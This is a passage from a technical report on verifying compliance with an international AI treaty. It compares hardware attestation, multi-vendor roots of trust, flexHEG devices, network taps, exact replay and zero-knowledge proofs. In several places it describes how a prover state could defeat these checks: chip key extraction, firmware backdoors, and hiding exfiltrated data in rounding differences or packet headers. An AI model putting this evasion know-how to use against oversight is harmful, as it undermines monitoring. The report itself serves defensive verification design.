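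The vendor's keys might be good enough even if some attacks succeed. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of what a state has declared, inspects sites, monitors them remotely and takes environmental samples. These measures cannot make it impossible for the state to divert nuclear material, but they make a diversion likely to leave evidence. Ansari wants the same standard for AI hardware and works out what it would mean for different attackers.

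A company trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly attack firmware and software. Signed firmware and secure boot can largely prevent these attacks. A well-funded criminal group might also recover keys by measuring a chip's power use, or make the chip skip a check by disturbing its voltage. For both, Ansari wants cheating to cost more than compliance. A state could go further and open the chip, probe its wires or edit its circuits with an ion beam. The hardware doesn't have to stop these attacks if they leave signs that inspectors could find later.

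The standard is plausible because laboratory attacks on chips are slow, and a state would have to repeat them on each one. Suppose the prover has altered 100 of its 10,000 GPUs, and inspectors choose 300 at random for examination. If an examination always recognises an altered chip, the chance of missing all of them is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{10{,}000}\right)^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

The prover would face roughly a 95% chance of discovery, which few states would accept if the penalty were serious.

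The calculation fails if every chip has been altered. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from a state, which might insert a backdoor during design or manufacture. The inspectors' sample would then contain no sound chip to compare with the others. Examining chips also would not reveal the misuse of a key. A public log of every certificate that a vendor issues would help to expose certificates for chips that don't exist, but it would not expose a forger who has a real chip's secret.

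### What people have built on a single root

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype that links a model's safety test to its later use. The model's owner can first have a TEE compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. For the audit, the owner and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation, then the owner sends it encrypted weights and the auditor sends it encrypted test questions and code. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the score to the model and the test. Later, a user who sends the model a prompt receives an attestation with the answer, showing that the audited model processed the prompt and produced the answer.

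The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| CPU without enclave, same number of cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

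The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger, more expensive machine, so it cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU alone. At these prices, it cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, which matches the CPU without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of as little as five times on GPUs with confidential computing.

The prototype shows that a single root can support the whole chain from an audit to an individual answer. It doesn't show whether anyone should trust that root, because Amazon supplied the enclave technology, held the signing authority and operated the machines. In a treaty, this arrangement would be like letting the prover certify its own chips. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that the parties must trust the hardware vendor and suggest running the audit on several kinds of TEE.

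The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined tested whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation on data that neither would show the other. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the participants used an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The joint computation succeeded. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. The pilot did not set out to test attestation, and the participants used Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services to appraise the attestation reports. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of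 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not protected any real confidential material.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported in August that outside evaluators had run private questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a TEE on Google's cloud with an H100. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions. Because Google both owned the model and ran the machines, the evaluators depended on the chip makers not to help Google, much as a treaty verifier would depend on them not to help the prover. One of the evaluators was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, so a foreign government body trusted hardware vendors' keys to keep its secrets from an American company. However, Singapore is not a rival of the United States, and a forged attestation would have exposed only some of the institute's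 test questions.

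## The case for spreading trust over several roots

A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU already produces reports under two vendors' roots. A cheat usually needs to forge only one of the two signatures, because the two chips attest to different facts.

### When a second vendor adds a dependency

In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI confidentially, the CPU's vendor vouches for the virtual machine and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. *KNOX* (2026), which proposes a regulatory sandbox for generative models, likewise requires both an Intel quote and an NVIDIA token. A false quote alone could hide a forbidden program, and a false token alone could hide altered GPU firmware. A false quote would do lasting damage in *KNOX*. The virtual machine creates a signing key at startup and the hardware attests to that key only once, so one forged quote would make every later signature look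 genuine.

Suppose each root has a 10% chance of compromise during the life of a treaty, and the two chances are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19,$$

so adding the second vendor nearly doubles the risk. A verifier can't avoid this by picking the better of the two. Ansari considers NVIDIA's TEE more relevant to frontier AI than AMD's because it is on the accelerator itself, but the verifier still needs the CPU's report to learn which model is running. Intel's online appraisal service can check both kinds of evidence together, as Patidar and colleagues describe. This is convenient, but the verdict on the NVIDIA chip then depends on Intel too.

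Trust is spread only when separate roots attest to the same fact, so that a false claim succeeds only if all of them fail. If two roots each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of each other, the risk of a false claim succeeding would be $0.1^2$, or 1%.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system with this kind of redundancy. It processes people's data inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), and its privacy claims fail only if the hardware maker's guarantees fail and the platform's operator is also dishonest. Under a treaty, the operator is the prover, the party whose compliance is being checked, so verifiers can't count its honesty as a second safeguard.

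### Agreement among several vendors

The most direct way to get redundancy is to run the same computation on different vendors' chips and compare the results. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that spread a task over $n$ separately run servers and stay secure if at least $t$ of them are honest. Ideally each server has a different kind of TEE, so that a flaw in Intel's SGX, for example, compromises only one server. The user asks every TEE for the hash of its code and checks that the hashes match.

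A treaty verifier could require chips from $k$ of $n$ vendors to support a claim before accepting it. Suppose the declared data centre's log records that an approved model gave a certain answer on an Intel server. Someone with Intel's keys could forge the attestation for that answer, but repeating the request on an AMD server would expose a false answer. This checks whether the log's entries are accurate, but it doesn't detect work left out of the log.

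There are few vendors to choose from. Intel and AMD both sell CPUs with suitable TEEs, but Sakurai had to test Arm's equivalent, CCA, on an emulator because no production hardware was available. There is even less choice among accelerators, most of which NVIDIA designs. Repeating a large model's work on CPUs would be very slow. Different accelerators also round numbers differently, so two runs may give different answers even if nobody has cheated. Baker and colleagues treat this variation as something verification has to control. The verifier could save money by repeating only a random sample of the work.

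The servers also need to be managed separately. Dauterman and colleagues point out that renting machines from several cloud companies achieves little if one developer's password controls them all. A prover that owns every machine has the same control, so at least one of the repeats should run somewhere it doesn't control. Arranging this between organisations takes effort even when they are on good terms. Meta, for example, at first needed months to add each new advertiser to a system for joint computation on secret data.

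### Endorsing particular chips

A forged attestation has to identify a chip, so if inspectors listed the chips in the declared data centre, the verifier could reject any report that identified a chip not on the list. An owner endorsement turns the list into certificates, each containing a chip's identifier and signed by a party other than the vendor.

AMD's VLEK, the alternative signing key for cloud providers, does not add a second root of trust. According to Sakurai, a provider requests the key for a particular machine, whose firmware then signs reports with it. The certificate ties those reports to the provider. But AMD derives the key from a seed that it keeps, so AMD could forge reports in the provider's name.

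With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner collects an identifier that appears in each machine's Intel certificate and signs a statement containing it. A verifier then checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the certificate. Intel designed this for SGX and TDX only.

Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, using the certificate format that secure websites use. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on a TDX quote, or 36% of the time for ordinary verification. On SGX it took about 5.5 milliseconds, but this was only 4.5% of the ordinary time because ordinary verification there included a call to a remote Microsoft service. Running the extra check once for each of the declared data centre's 1,250 servers would add about 6.5 seconds, so speed is no obstacle. The endorsing body can also revoke a chip's certificate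 without waiting for the vendor.

TEE Anchor endorses the chip's identifier rather than its signing key, because signing keys change with firmware updates. This makes the system easier to maintain, but someone with AMD's certificate-signing key could issue a false certificate containing a listed chip's identifier, and the endorsement would match. A forger with that chip's own secret would also pass. The endorsement does stop a report from an invented chip with a new identifier, or from a real chip that the prover has taken apart at another site.

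Sakurai assumes that the endorsing organisation is trustworthy and that the attacker can't touch its machines. Neither assumption holds if the prover endorses its own chips. Inspectors from both sides would have to record the chips on arrival and seal them in place. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai also describes, is closer to this kind of shared oversight. Several independent organisations maintain a signed registry of chips and their locations. Members may have to witness a machine in person, and each addition needs a majority vote. Sakurai treats these steps as extra work that a single organisation can avoid, but rival states would probably not believe the registry without them.

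### Moving approval from the vendor to the treaty parties

Vendors also publish which firmware versions are acceptable, and the treaty parties could take over that decision. *SRAS* (Tian, She and Li, 2024), a paper by three Intel engineers, proposes a way for several organisations to appraise each other's TEEs without making one of them, or an outsider, the judge. They first agree on a policy that lists acceptable firmware and software. Each then runs an identical appraisal program in its own SGX enclave. The enclaves check each other's quotes, which contain a hash of the policy, so no party can apply a different one without the others noticing. The firmware data come from the agreed policy, so a dishonest administrator can no longer change the verdict by altering a local copy of Intel's data. The prototype completed authentication in under a second.

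Rival states could use such a policy to refuse firmware that a vendor called current. But they would still depend on Intel's keys, because Tian and colleagues assume that the SGX hardware and Intel's own enclaves are sound.

In *CCxTrust*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences object that users must rely on the device manufacturer's root of trust and can't manage it themselves. Their system adds a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and measurements. An owner's certificate authority registers each machine and afterwards checks the trusted execution environment's signatures directly, without following the vendor's certificates. If the authority stored each chip's signing key, a vendor could not get a nonexistent chip accepted later, though the authority would have to store new keys after firmware updates.

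The TPM's measurements give the verifier some evidence that doesn't come from the CPU. But Shang and colleagues assume that both chips are secure, and TPMs have had flaws too. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack on TPM attestation that didn't need physical access. Shang and colleagues built their prototype on an AMD server, where their protected version of the TPM ran about 16% slower than a standard one.

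Neither system controls what firmware a chip will run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes security hardware that accepts an update only if $k$ of $n$ named parties have signed it. A stolen vendor key would then be useless by itself. Major changes could require more signatures than small adjustments. Existing chips accept the vendor's signature alone, so the scheme would need new hardware or the vendor's help. If rival states must both sign every update, either can also block the repair of a flaw.

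### A jointly built processor in a sealed enclosure

The update rule is part of a larger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which a three-part series set out in April 2025. The series overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes placing an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" of open design. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, checks what the chip is doing, and signs claims about it. An attempt to open the enclosure erases the signing key.

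In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor can then treat the AI chip as a black box. It monitors the traffic, recomputes random samples of the work and compares the results, so the verifier would no longer have to rely on the GPU's own report. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU for this task.

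The parties might retrofit an interlock by replacing a server's network card. The card can monitor traffic between servers but must read the GPU's memory through other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated prover may be able to falsify the data the card reads. Baker and colleagues group flexHEGs with devices that tap the network, and they also expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware near the chip.

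With a single guarantee processor, the verifier would still depend on one root, even if both sides had helped design it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adapts the idea to two rival blocs. Each bloc designs and makes its own processor to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one bloc's processor can't produce a false claim if the other's works correctly. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device too, as long as the blocs didn't collude. In the paper's example, the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

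Both blocs must still trust the enclosure around whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. They reject the same exchange for the guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw that let it restrict its rival's computing. They say even the best current enclosures would probably not keep out a state, but verification only requires that inspectors can see that someone has broken in.

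The blocs would also have to watch each other's factories. Aarne and Petrie want representatives on site and detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of examining at least one would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

To guard against invented devices, each party that monitors production could publish its own table of the devices' public keys, and outsiders could compare the tables.

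No full flexHEG exists. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a retrofitted version could take two to four years if integration proved simple, so a project that started in April 2025 would finish between 2027 and 2029. If manufacturers built the system into their AI chips, it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before those chips displaced older ones in frontier AI development.

### Which compromises each design covers

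In the table, "covered" means that a compromise at one vendor, or in one bloc, cannot by itself make a false claim succeed. For agreement among vendors, the claim is that a particular program produced a particular output.

| Compromise | Agreement among vendors | Owner endorsement | Joint approval | flexHEG with two blocs' processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a certificate-signing key | Covered | Covered only for unlisted identifiers | Covered if the parties store each chip's key | Covered |
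| Retained device secrets | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Misuse of a firmware-signing key | Covered | Not covered | Covered only on hardware that requires joint signatures | Covered |
| Hidden hardware function | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in the processors, but not in a shared enclosure |
| Extraction of one device's key | Covered unless the method works on every vendor's chips | Covered only for chips outside the listed site | Not covered | Depends on the enclosure |
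| False verdict or withdrawal of an online service | False verdicts covered; withdrawal may prevent agreement | Not covered, but the endorser can revoke chips itself | False verdicts covered; withdrawal still hampers updates | False verdicts covered; either bloc can obstruct |

Owner endorsement is the cheapest of the four options and the easiest to add to existing chips, but it doesn't stop a forger who holds a listed chip's secret. Agreement and two-bloc processors protect against far more, as long as the vendors or blocs don't fail together.

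### Failures that hit every root at once

A simple model from reliability engineering shows how much this condition matters. Let each root fail with probability $p$, and let a share $b$ of those failures come from a common cause that defeats every root. The chance that all $n$ roots fail is then about

$$bp + \big((1-b)\,p\big)^n.$$

The first term is the common failure. The second is the chance that every root fails separately. With $p = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, both chosen only for illustration, the results are:

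| Roots | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 30% of failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

The second root removes about two-thirds of the risk, and the third barely helps. Adding more roots cannot bring the risk below $bp$, which is 3% here. Reducing the common share to 10% would lower the risk with two roots to 1.8%. A treaty body with two roots should therefore make them more different before it looks for a third.

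Requiring every root to agree also produces more false alarms. Suppose each vendor's check wrongly rejects an honest server once in 1,000 attempts, perhaps because a certificate has expired. If the verifier checks the 1,250 servers once a day, one vendor's checks will cause about 1.25 false alarms a day. Requiring three vendors to agree raises that to about 3.75. Inspectors who see several false alarms a day may stop taking alarms seriously, and a prover could hide a real violation among the false ones.

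Accepting any two of the three roots would reduce false alarms to about one every nine months, if the errors are independent. But a forger would then need only two roots, and the chance that at least two fail is 4.4% in the example, compared with 3.0% for all three.

The voting rule also determines who can obstruct verification. If all three vendors must agree, any one can stop verification by withdrawing. Petrie and Aarne similarly worry that, with several guarantee processors, a single compromised one might sabotage the AI chip. In a device that locks whenever two blocs' processors disagree, either bloc could try to shut down the other's data centres.

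### How independent the roots could be

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all subject to the US government. If it could compel one of them to help with a forgery, it could probably compel all three. For that kind of failure $b$ is close to 1, and the formula gives 10% no matter how many American vendors take part.

The companies also share suppliers and design choices. TSMC in Taiwan makes processors for both AMD and NVIDIA. Intel and AMD both encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and Sakurai identifies this as a major cause of physical attacks that work against both. If every server runs the same approved program, they all share any flaw in it. Dauterman and colleagues say that protecting against this would require separately written versions of the program or a mathematical proof that it is correct.

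The appraisal service can also bring back a single point of failure. In the system of Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, only components signed by a trusted authority may fetch the vendors' data over the network. If the same authority signed the components for every vendor, a forger would need to control only that authority. Each treaty party would be safer running components it had checked itself.

For a treaty between two rivals, who controls the roots matters more than how many there are. A Chinese inspector at an American data centre has to consider that American vendors might help their own government. Adding a second American vendor would do little to reassure the inspector, but adding a root under Chinese control would. The American side would then object to having a Chinese chip so close to its models' weights. The two-bloc flexHEG design is meant to satisfy both sides, since neither processor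 can send anything out without the other's authorization.

Chinese TEEs could supply such a root. Hygon makes server processors from a design that AMD licensed to a joint venture in 2016. Its China Secure Virtualization protects whole virtual machines much as AMD's SEV does, but uses Chinese encryption standards and Hygon's own root certificate. AMD and Hygon cannot sign for each other's chips, although a flaw in the inherited design could affect both. Huawei's Kunpeng processors are based on Arm's architecture, and their TEE uses Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure part. Huawei therefore shares less with Intel and AMD than Hygon does. Foreign researchers have probably tested both Chinese companies' TEEs much less than Intel's and AMD's, so an American verifier would have little evidence of how well they resist attack.

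A Hygon or Kunpeng root would attest only the CPU. If that CPU were paired with an NVIDIA GPU, its root would be one more dependency, as Intel's is, because verification would still rely on NVIDIA's root for the GPU. To get redundancy for the AI work itself, the parties would have to repeat samples of it on Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, or monitor the GPU from outside with processors that both blocs had built.

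## The case for verifying without mutually trusted chips

Even a device with one processor from each bloc has parts that both sides must trust, such as the enclosure around the circuit that compares the two outputs. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building a processor or AI accelerator that two rival states could both trust. Instead, each side would bring computers it trusts, and the system would release a result only when both sides' computers agreed.

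Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of an arms control agreement could trust for checking nuclear warheads, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI processors are far more complex, and a manufacturer can alter a chip without changing its visible layout. New hardware would also take years, whereas Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the machines it monitors. Baker and colleagues argue that if the chips that run AI also do the verifying, fixing a flaw in the verification may mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

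Under this approach, a thief with NVIDIA's keys could still forge attestation reports, but the verifier would not rely on them. It would instead check whether the data leaving the site match what the approved models would have produced.

### From the network tap to a verdict

In Cankaya's design, a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, watches each link between the AI servers and the outside world. Recording goes on all the time:

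1. A user's request enters the declared data centre over a tapped link, and the answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap computes hashes of groups of data packets without working out what they contain. It sends out only the hashes.
3. The prover receives a copy of everything the tap sends, computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which piece of work.

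Each hash commits the prover to the data behind it, because different data would give a different hash. The prover therefore has to settle its account before it knows which parts the verifier will examine. Checking can happen at any later time:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into an isolated room at the prover's site.
2. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computation.
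3. At least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, confirm that the data match the hashes. Each set then reruns the model and examines whether the use was allowed.
4. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive a minimal result, which may be only a list of the hashes that passed.

Missing data, or data that don't match their hash, count as a failed challenge. If a rerun gives a different output, the prover may have lied about the work or a technical fault may have occurred. If the computers' results differ, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate.

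For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around pods of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heavy traffic between GPUs never crosses a tap. Training would need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on much faster links.

Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, though Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps do not stop the work itself. If the prover secretly trained a model in the declared data centre and used it to answer customers, a rerun with the approved model would give different answers. The verifier could also require the machines to fill their memory with random data, which would erase a hidden model, and then ask for random pieces of that data to check that they had done so. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its disks.

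Hashing the contents of packets does not cover their headers, and the prover could hide messages in header fields that have to be unpredictable for security reasons. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. To prevent either side from controlling the random numbers, each first commits to a number of its own. Both then reveal and combine their numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random.

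### Why the glass is the part both sides inspect

The verifier relies on the tap, so the prover has reason to fear that it will leak secrets. An optical splitter addresses most of this concern. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through two. It has no software or circuits, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The prover gets an exact copy of the tap's output but cannot alter what the verifier receives.

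A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover adds its own retransmitter, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, sent at times the tap cannot control. The retransmitter could change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device. Each digital component is trusted by one side and watched by the other, but both sides depend on the splitters that make the copies.

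The same applies to the optical isolators, which let light pass in only one direction. Cankaya also wants joint inspection of the enclosures that stop anyone from running a cable around the taps. If an inspection would destroy a component, the design should let either side remove it without warning and take it to a laboratory.

Even computers that only one side trusts are hard to obtain. Cankaya assumes that a state should distrust any information-processing chip it did not make and assemble at home. Few states could meet that standard, and by that standard even an American verifier could not trust the AMD and NVIDIA chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The design therefore keeps the trusted part as small as possible.

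### A small comparer with a large, untrusted helper

Rerunning a large model at a practical speed requires an accelerator, which is far too complex for this kind of trust. Cankaya divides the job between the accelerator and a small trusted computer. The small computer holds the output that the prover claimed and gives the accelerator only the inputs. The accelerator runs the model, and the small computer compares the result with the claimed output. A compromised accelerator has to do the computation because it doesn't have access to the claimed output, which it could otherwise simply return. Comparing two strings of bits is simple enough that engineers could prove mathematically that the circuit does it correctly.

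Withholding the answer may not be enough if the accelerator's maker is working with the prover. The prover supplies the inputs and technical details, and could hide an instruction in them that only a compromised accelerator would recognise. Repeating the work on another company's hardware would help, as would a way to do it without an accelerator.

### Getting exactly the same answer twice

A rerun is most useful if it reproduces the original output exactly, but reruns on AI chips do not always do so. The chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With rounding to whole numbers, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once, and the resulting small rounding differences can change a word in the answer.

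If the verifier has to accept near matches, the prover can hide messages in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way, even with good statistical checks. At full use, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second. The declared data centre, with 10,000 GPUs, could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 46 days.

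*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the prover records the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. For parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the program's results matched those of four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit. One test compared 71 million intermediate values and found no differences. A verifier could therefore check work done on NVIDIA's chips without owning any.

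The cost is modest because the verifier reruns only samples. For 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the arithmetic is

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3{,}200 \times 6{,}000 \approx 3.8 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Cankaya calculates that three large server CPUs could do this in a day, and that imitating the rounding would multiply the work by at least ten.

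Exact replay still has gaps. The emulator does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts designs that most leading models use, although Cankaya expects it to extend to them. A few compressed models gave different results on every run because their software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which changes the rounding. The tests did not cover training, where such software is more common. Developers could avoid the rounding problem by running models in whole-number arithmetic, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical bits on CPU and GPU. The paper compares its speed only with a slow version of its own software, so it doesn't show how much speed a commercial operator would lose.

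*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes tolerating some mismatch and measuring it. The better an approved computation predicts each token, the less data the prover can hide.

### Cheating that is possible but unattractive

Cheating would still be possible. Cankaya relies on the covert-adversary argument, which holds that a state that wants to look compliant will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If the state would lose ten times what it hopes to gain, the chance of detection needs to be only a little over 10%.

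Even weak checks can reach that level, because a covert project must evade them every time. Suppose a hidden project needs to run 50 forbidden jobs and the system has only a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. This holds only if the detections are independent, and a state that had perfected an attack on a replica might escape all 50 times. Cankaya replies that such an attack would have to defeat every layer at once and also produce plausible hashes, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped.

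When a verifier detects a mismatch, it also has to determine the cause, which could be a forbidden job, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the prover can pass off half of its detected violations as malfunctions, the effective chance of detection is halved. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice, but does not specify the steps.

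### What 300 clean checks show

The chance that random checks find at least one violation is

$$D = 1 - (1-p)^n,$$

where $p$ is the share of records that are false or forbidden and $n$ is the number of records checked. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, $D$ is about 0.95, as in the earlier example of inspectors examining 300 GPUs. So if 300 checks find nothing, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the faulty share is below about 1%. That is, if the share were 1% or more, the checks would have had at least a 95% chance of finding something. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

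The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Every check recognises a fault when there is one. If half of the faults slip through, 300 clean checks support a bound of only 2%.
- The verifier chooses at random, after the prover has committed to the data, and the prover can't predict the choice.
- The records cover all the work in question. Sampling cannot find a job whose data crossed no tap, or one at a facility nobody declared.
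- The checks don't share a flaw. A backdoor that makes every rerun pass defeats 300 checks as easily as one.

Cankaya assumes about 17 billion requests a day for 200,000 GPUs, which would be 850 million for the declared data centre, so even 1% would be 8.5 million requests a day. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 forbidden requests that day, the verifier would have to check about 25 million. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing an unapproved model that serves many users, but poor at exposing a small covert operation that uses an approved one. Software that flags suspicious requests could improve the odds if the prover could not learn to evade it.

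### Proofs in place of the replay room

The replay room is awkward for the prover because the verifier's computers process the prover's weights and its users' data there. Zero-knowledge proofs could make the room unnecessary, since the verifier's computers wouldn't need the weights or the data.

To build such a proof, the prover rewrites the model's computation as a long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges that a false set of values would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one of the main techniques, the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. This is quick for the verifier, but the prover has to work through all the terms.

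Proving every answer would take a great deal of computation, but proving a sample would take much less. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so 100 GPUs, or 1% of those in the declared data centre, could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. By Cankaya's calculation, a day without a failed proof would limit the faulty share to 0.028%, with 95% confidence. Extrapolating from much smaller models, Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as much GPU time per proof, which would raise the limit to 0.28% for the same number of GPUs. However, newer proof systems are also faster.

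The prover can use less computation by committing to the weights and a record of the run, then revealing only the entries the verifier asks about. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* does this with a hash tree, in which one short value at the top fixes every entry below.

Rounding is also a problem for zero-knowledge proofs. They use whole numbers, so the output they prove may differ slightly from the one the GPU produced, and nobody has yet shown how to prove the GPU's exact rounding with a practical amount of computation. Proofs would replace the computers in the replay room, but the verifier would still need taps to know which outputs had left the site.

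### Attestation as one layer of six

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that states could use together, including layers based on chips and on taps. They expect that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Untrusted suppliers and flaws that may require new chips |
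| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers, compared with the declaration | Unfinished technology; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
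| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the prover's help | Hard for other countries to check |

Attestation belongs to the first layer. Baker and colleagues think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since the other layers involve inferring from outside what a chip is doing. They suggest states might begin with methods that are closer to ready and add secure chips later. The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. If a vendor's keys failed in such a regime, the verifier would lose one of its six sources of evidence.

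The layers are largely but not fully independent, because taps and sensors would both need trusted computers to rerun declared work, and a flaw in those computers could weaken both. Power readings also leave the amount of hidden computing uncertain. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a verifier could rerun the declared work and measure its energy use, but that the prover chooses the number format and data of any hidden work. These affect how much energy each operation uses, so the same unexplained power could come from a little hidden computing or a good deal more.

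### Side channels and guards

Taps are useless if data can get out another way, and servers can signal by radio, by sound or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections may be enough if the verifier can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. It estimates, based on three weeks of research, that these defenses would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster.

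At 5 kilobits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, but the same channel could carry 54 megabytes a day, or roughly 20,000 pages of plain text. The defence would keep a secretly trained model inside the building, but the prover could still receive the model's answers to short questions. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate checks on how busy the GPUs are.

All of this requires guards, cameras and inspectors at some of the most sensitive sites a state has. In Cankaya's plan, the verifier's radio and sound sensors can send only an alarm, and the prover's data stay in the building. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with escorts from the host country. Relying on the vendors' keys would be intrusive too, because a prover left alone with the machines could try to extract them.

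The replay room needs stricter protection than the servers because even a few leaked bits could matter to the prover. The verifier's computers could leak one bit at a time through deliberate failures, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Cankaya thinks the room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

### What people have built

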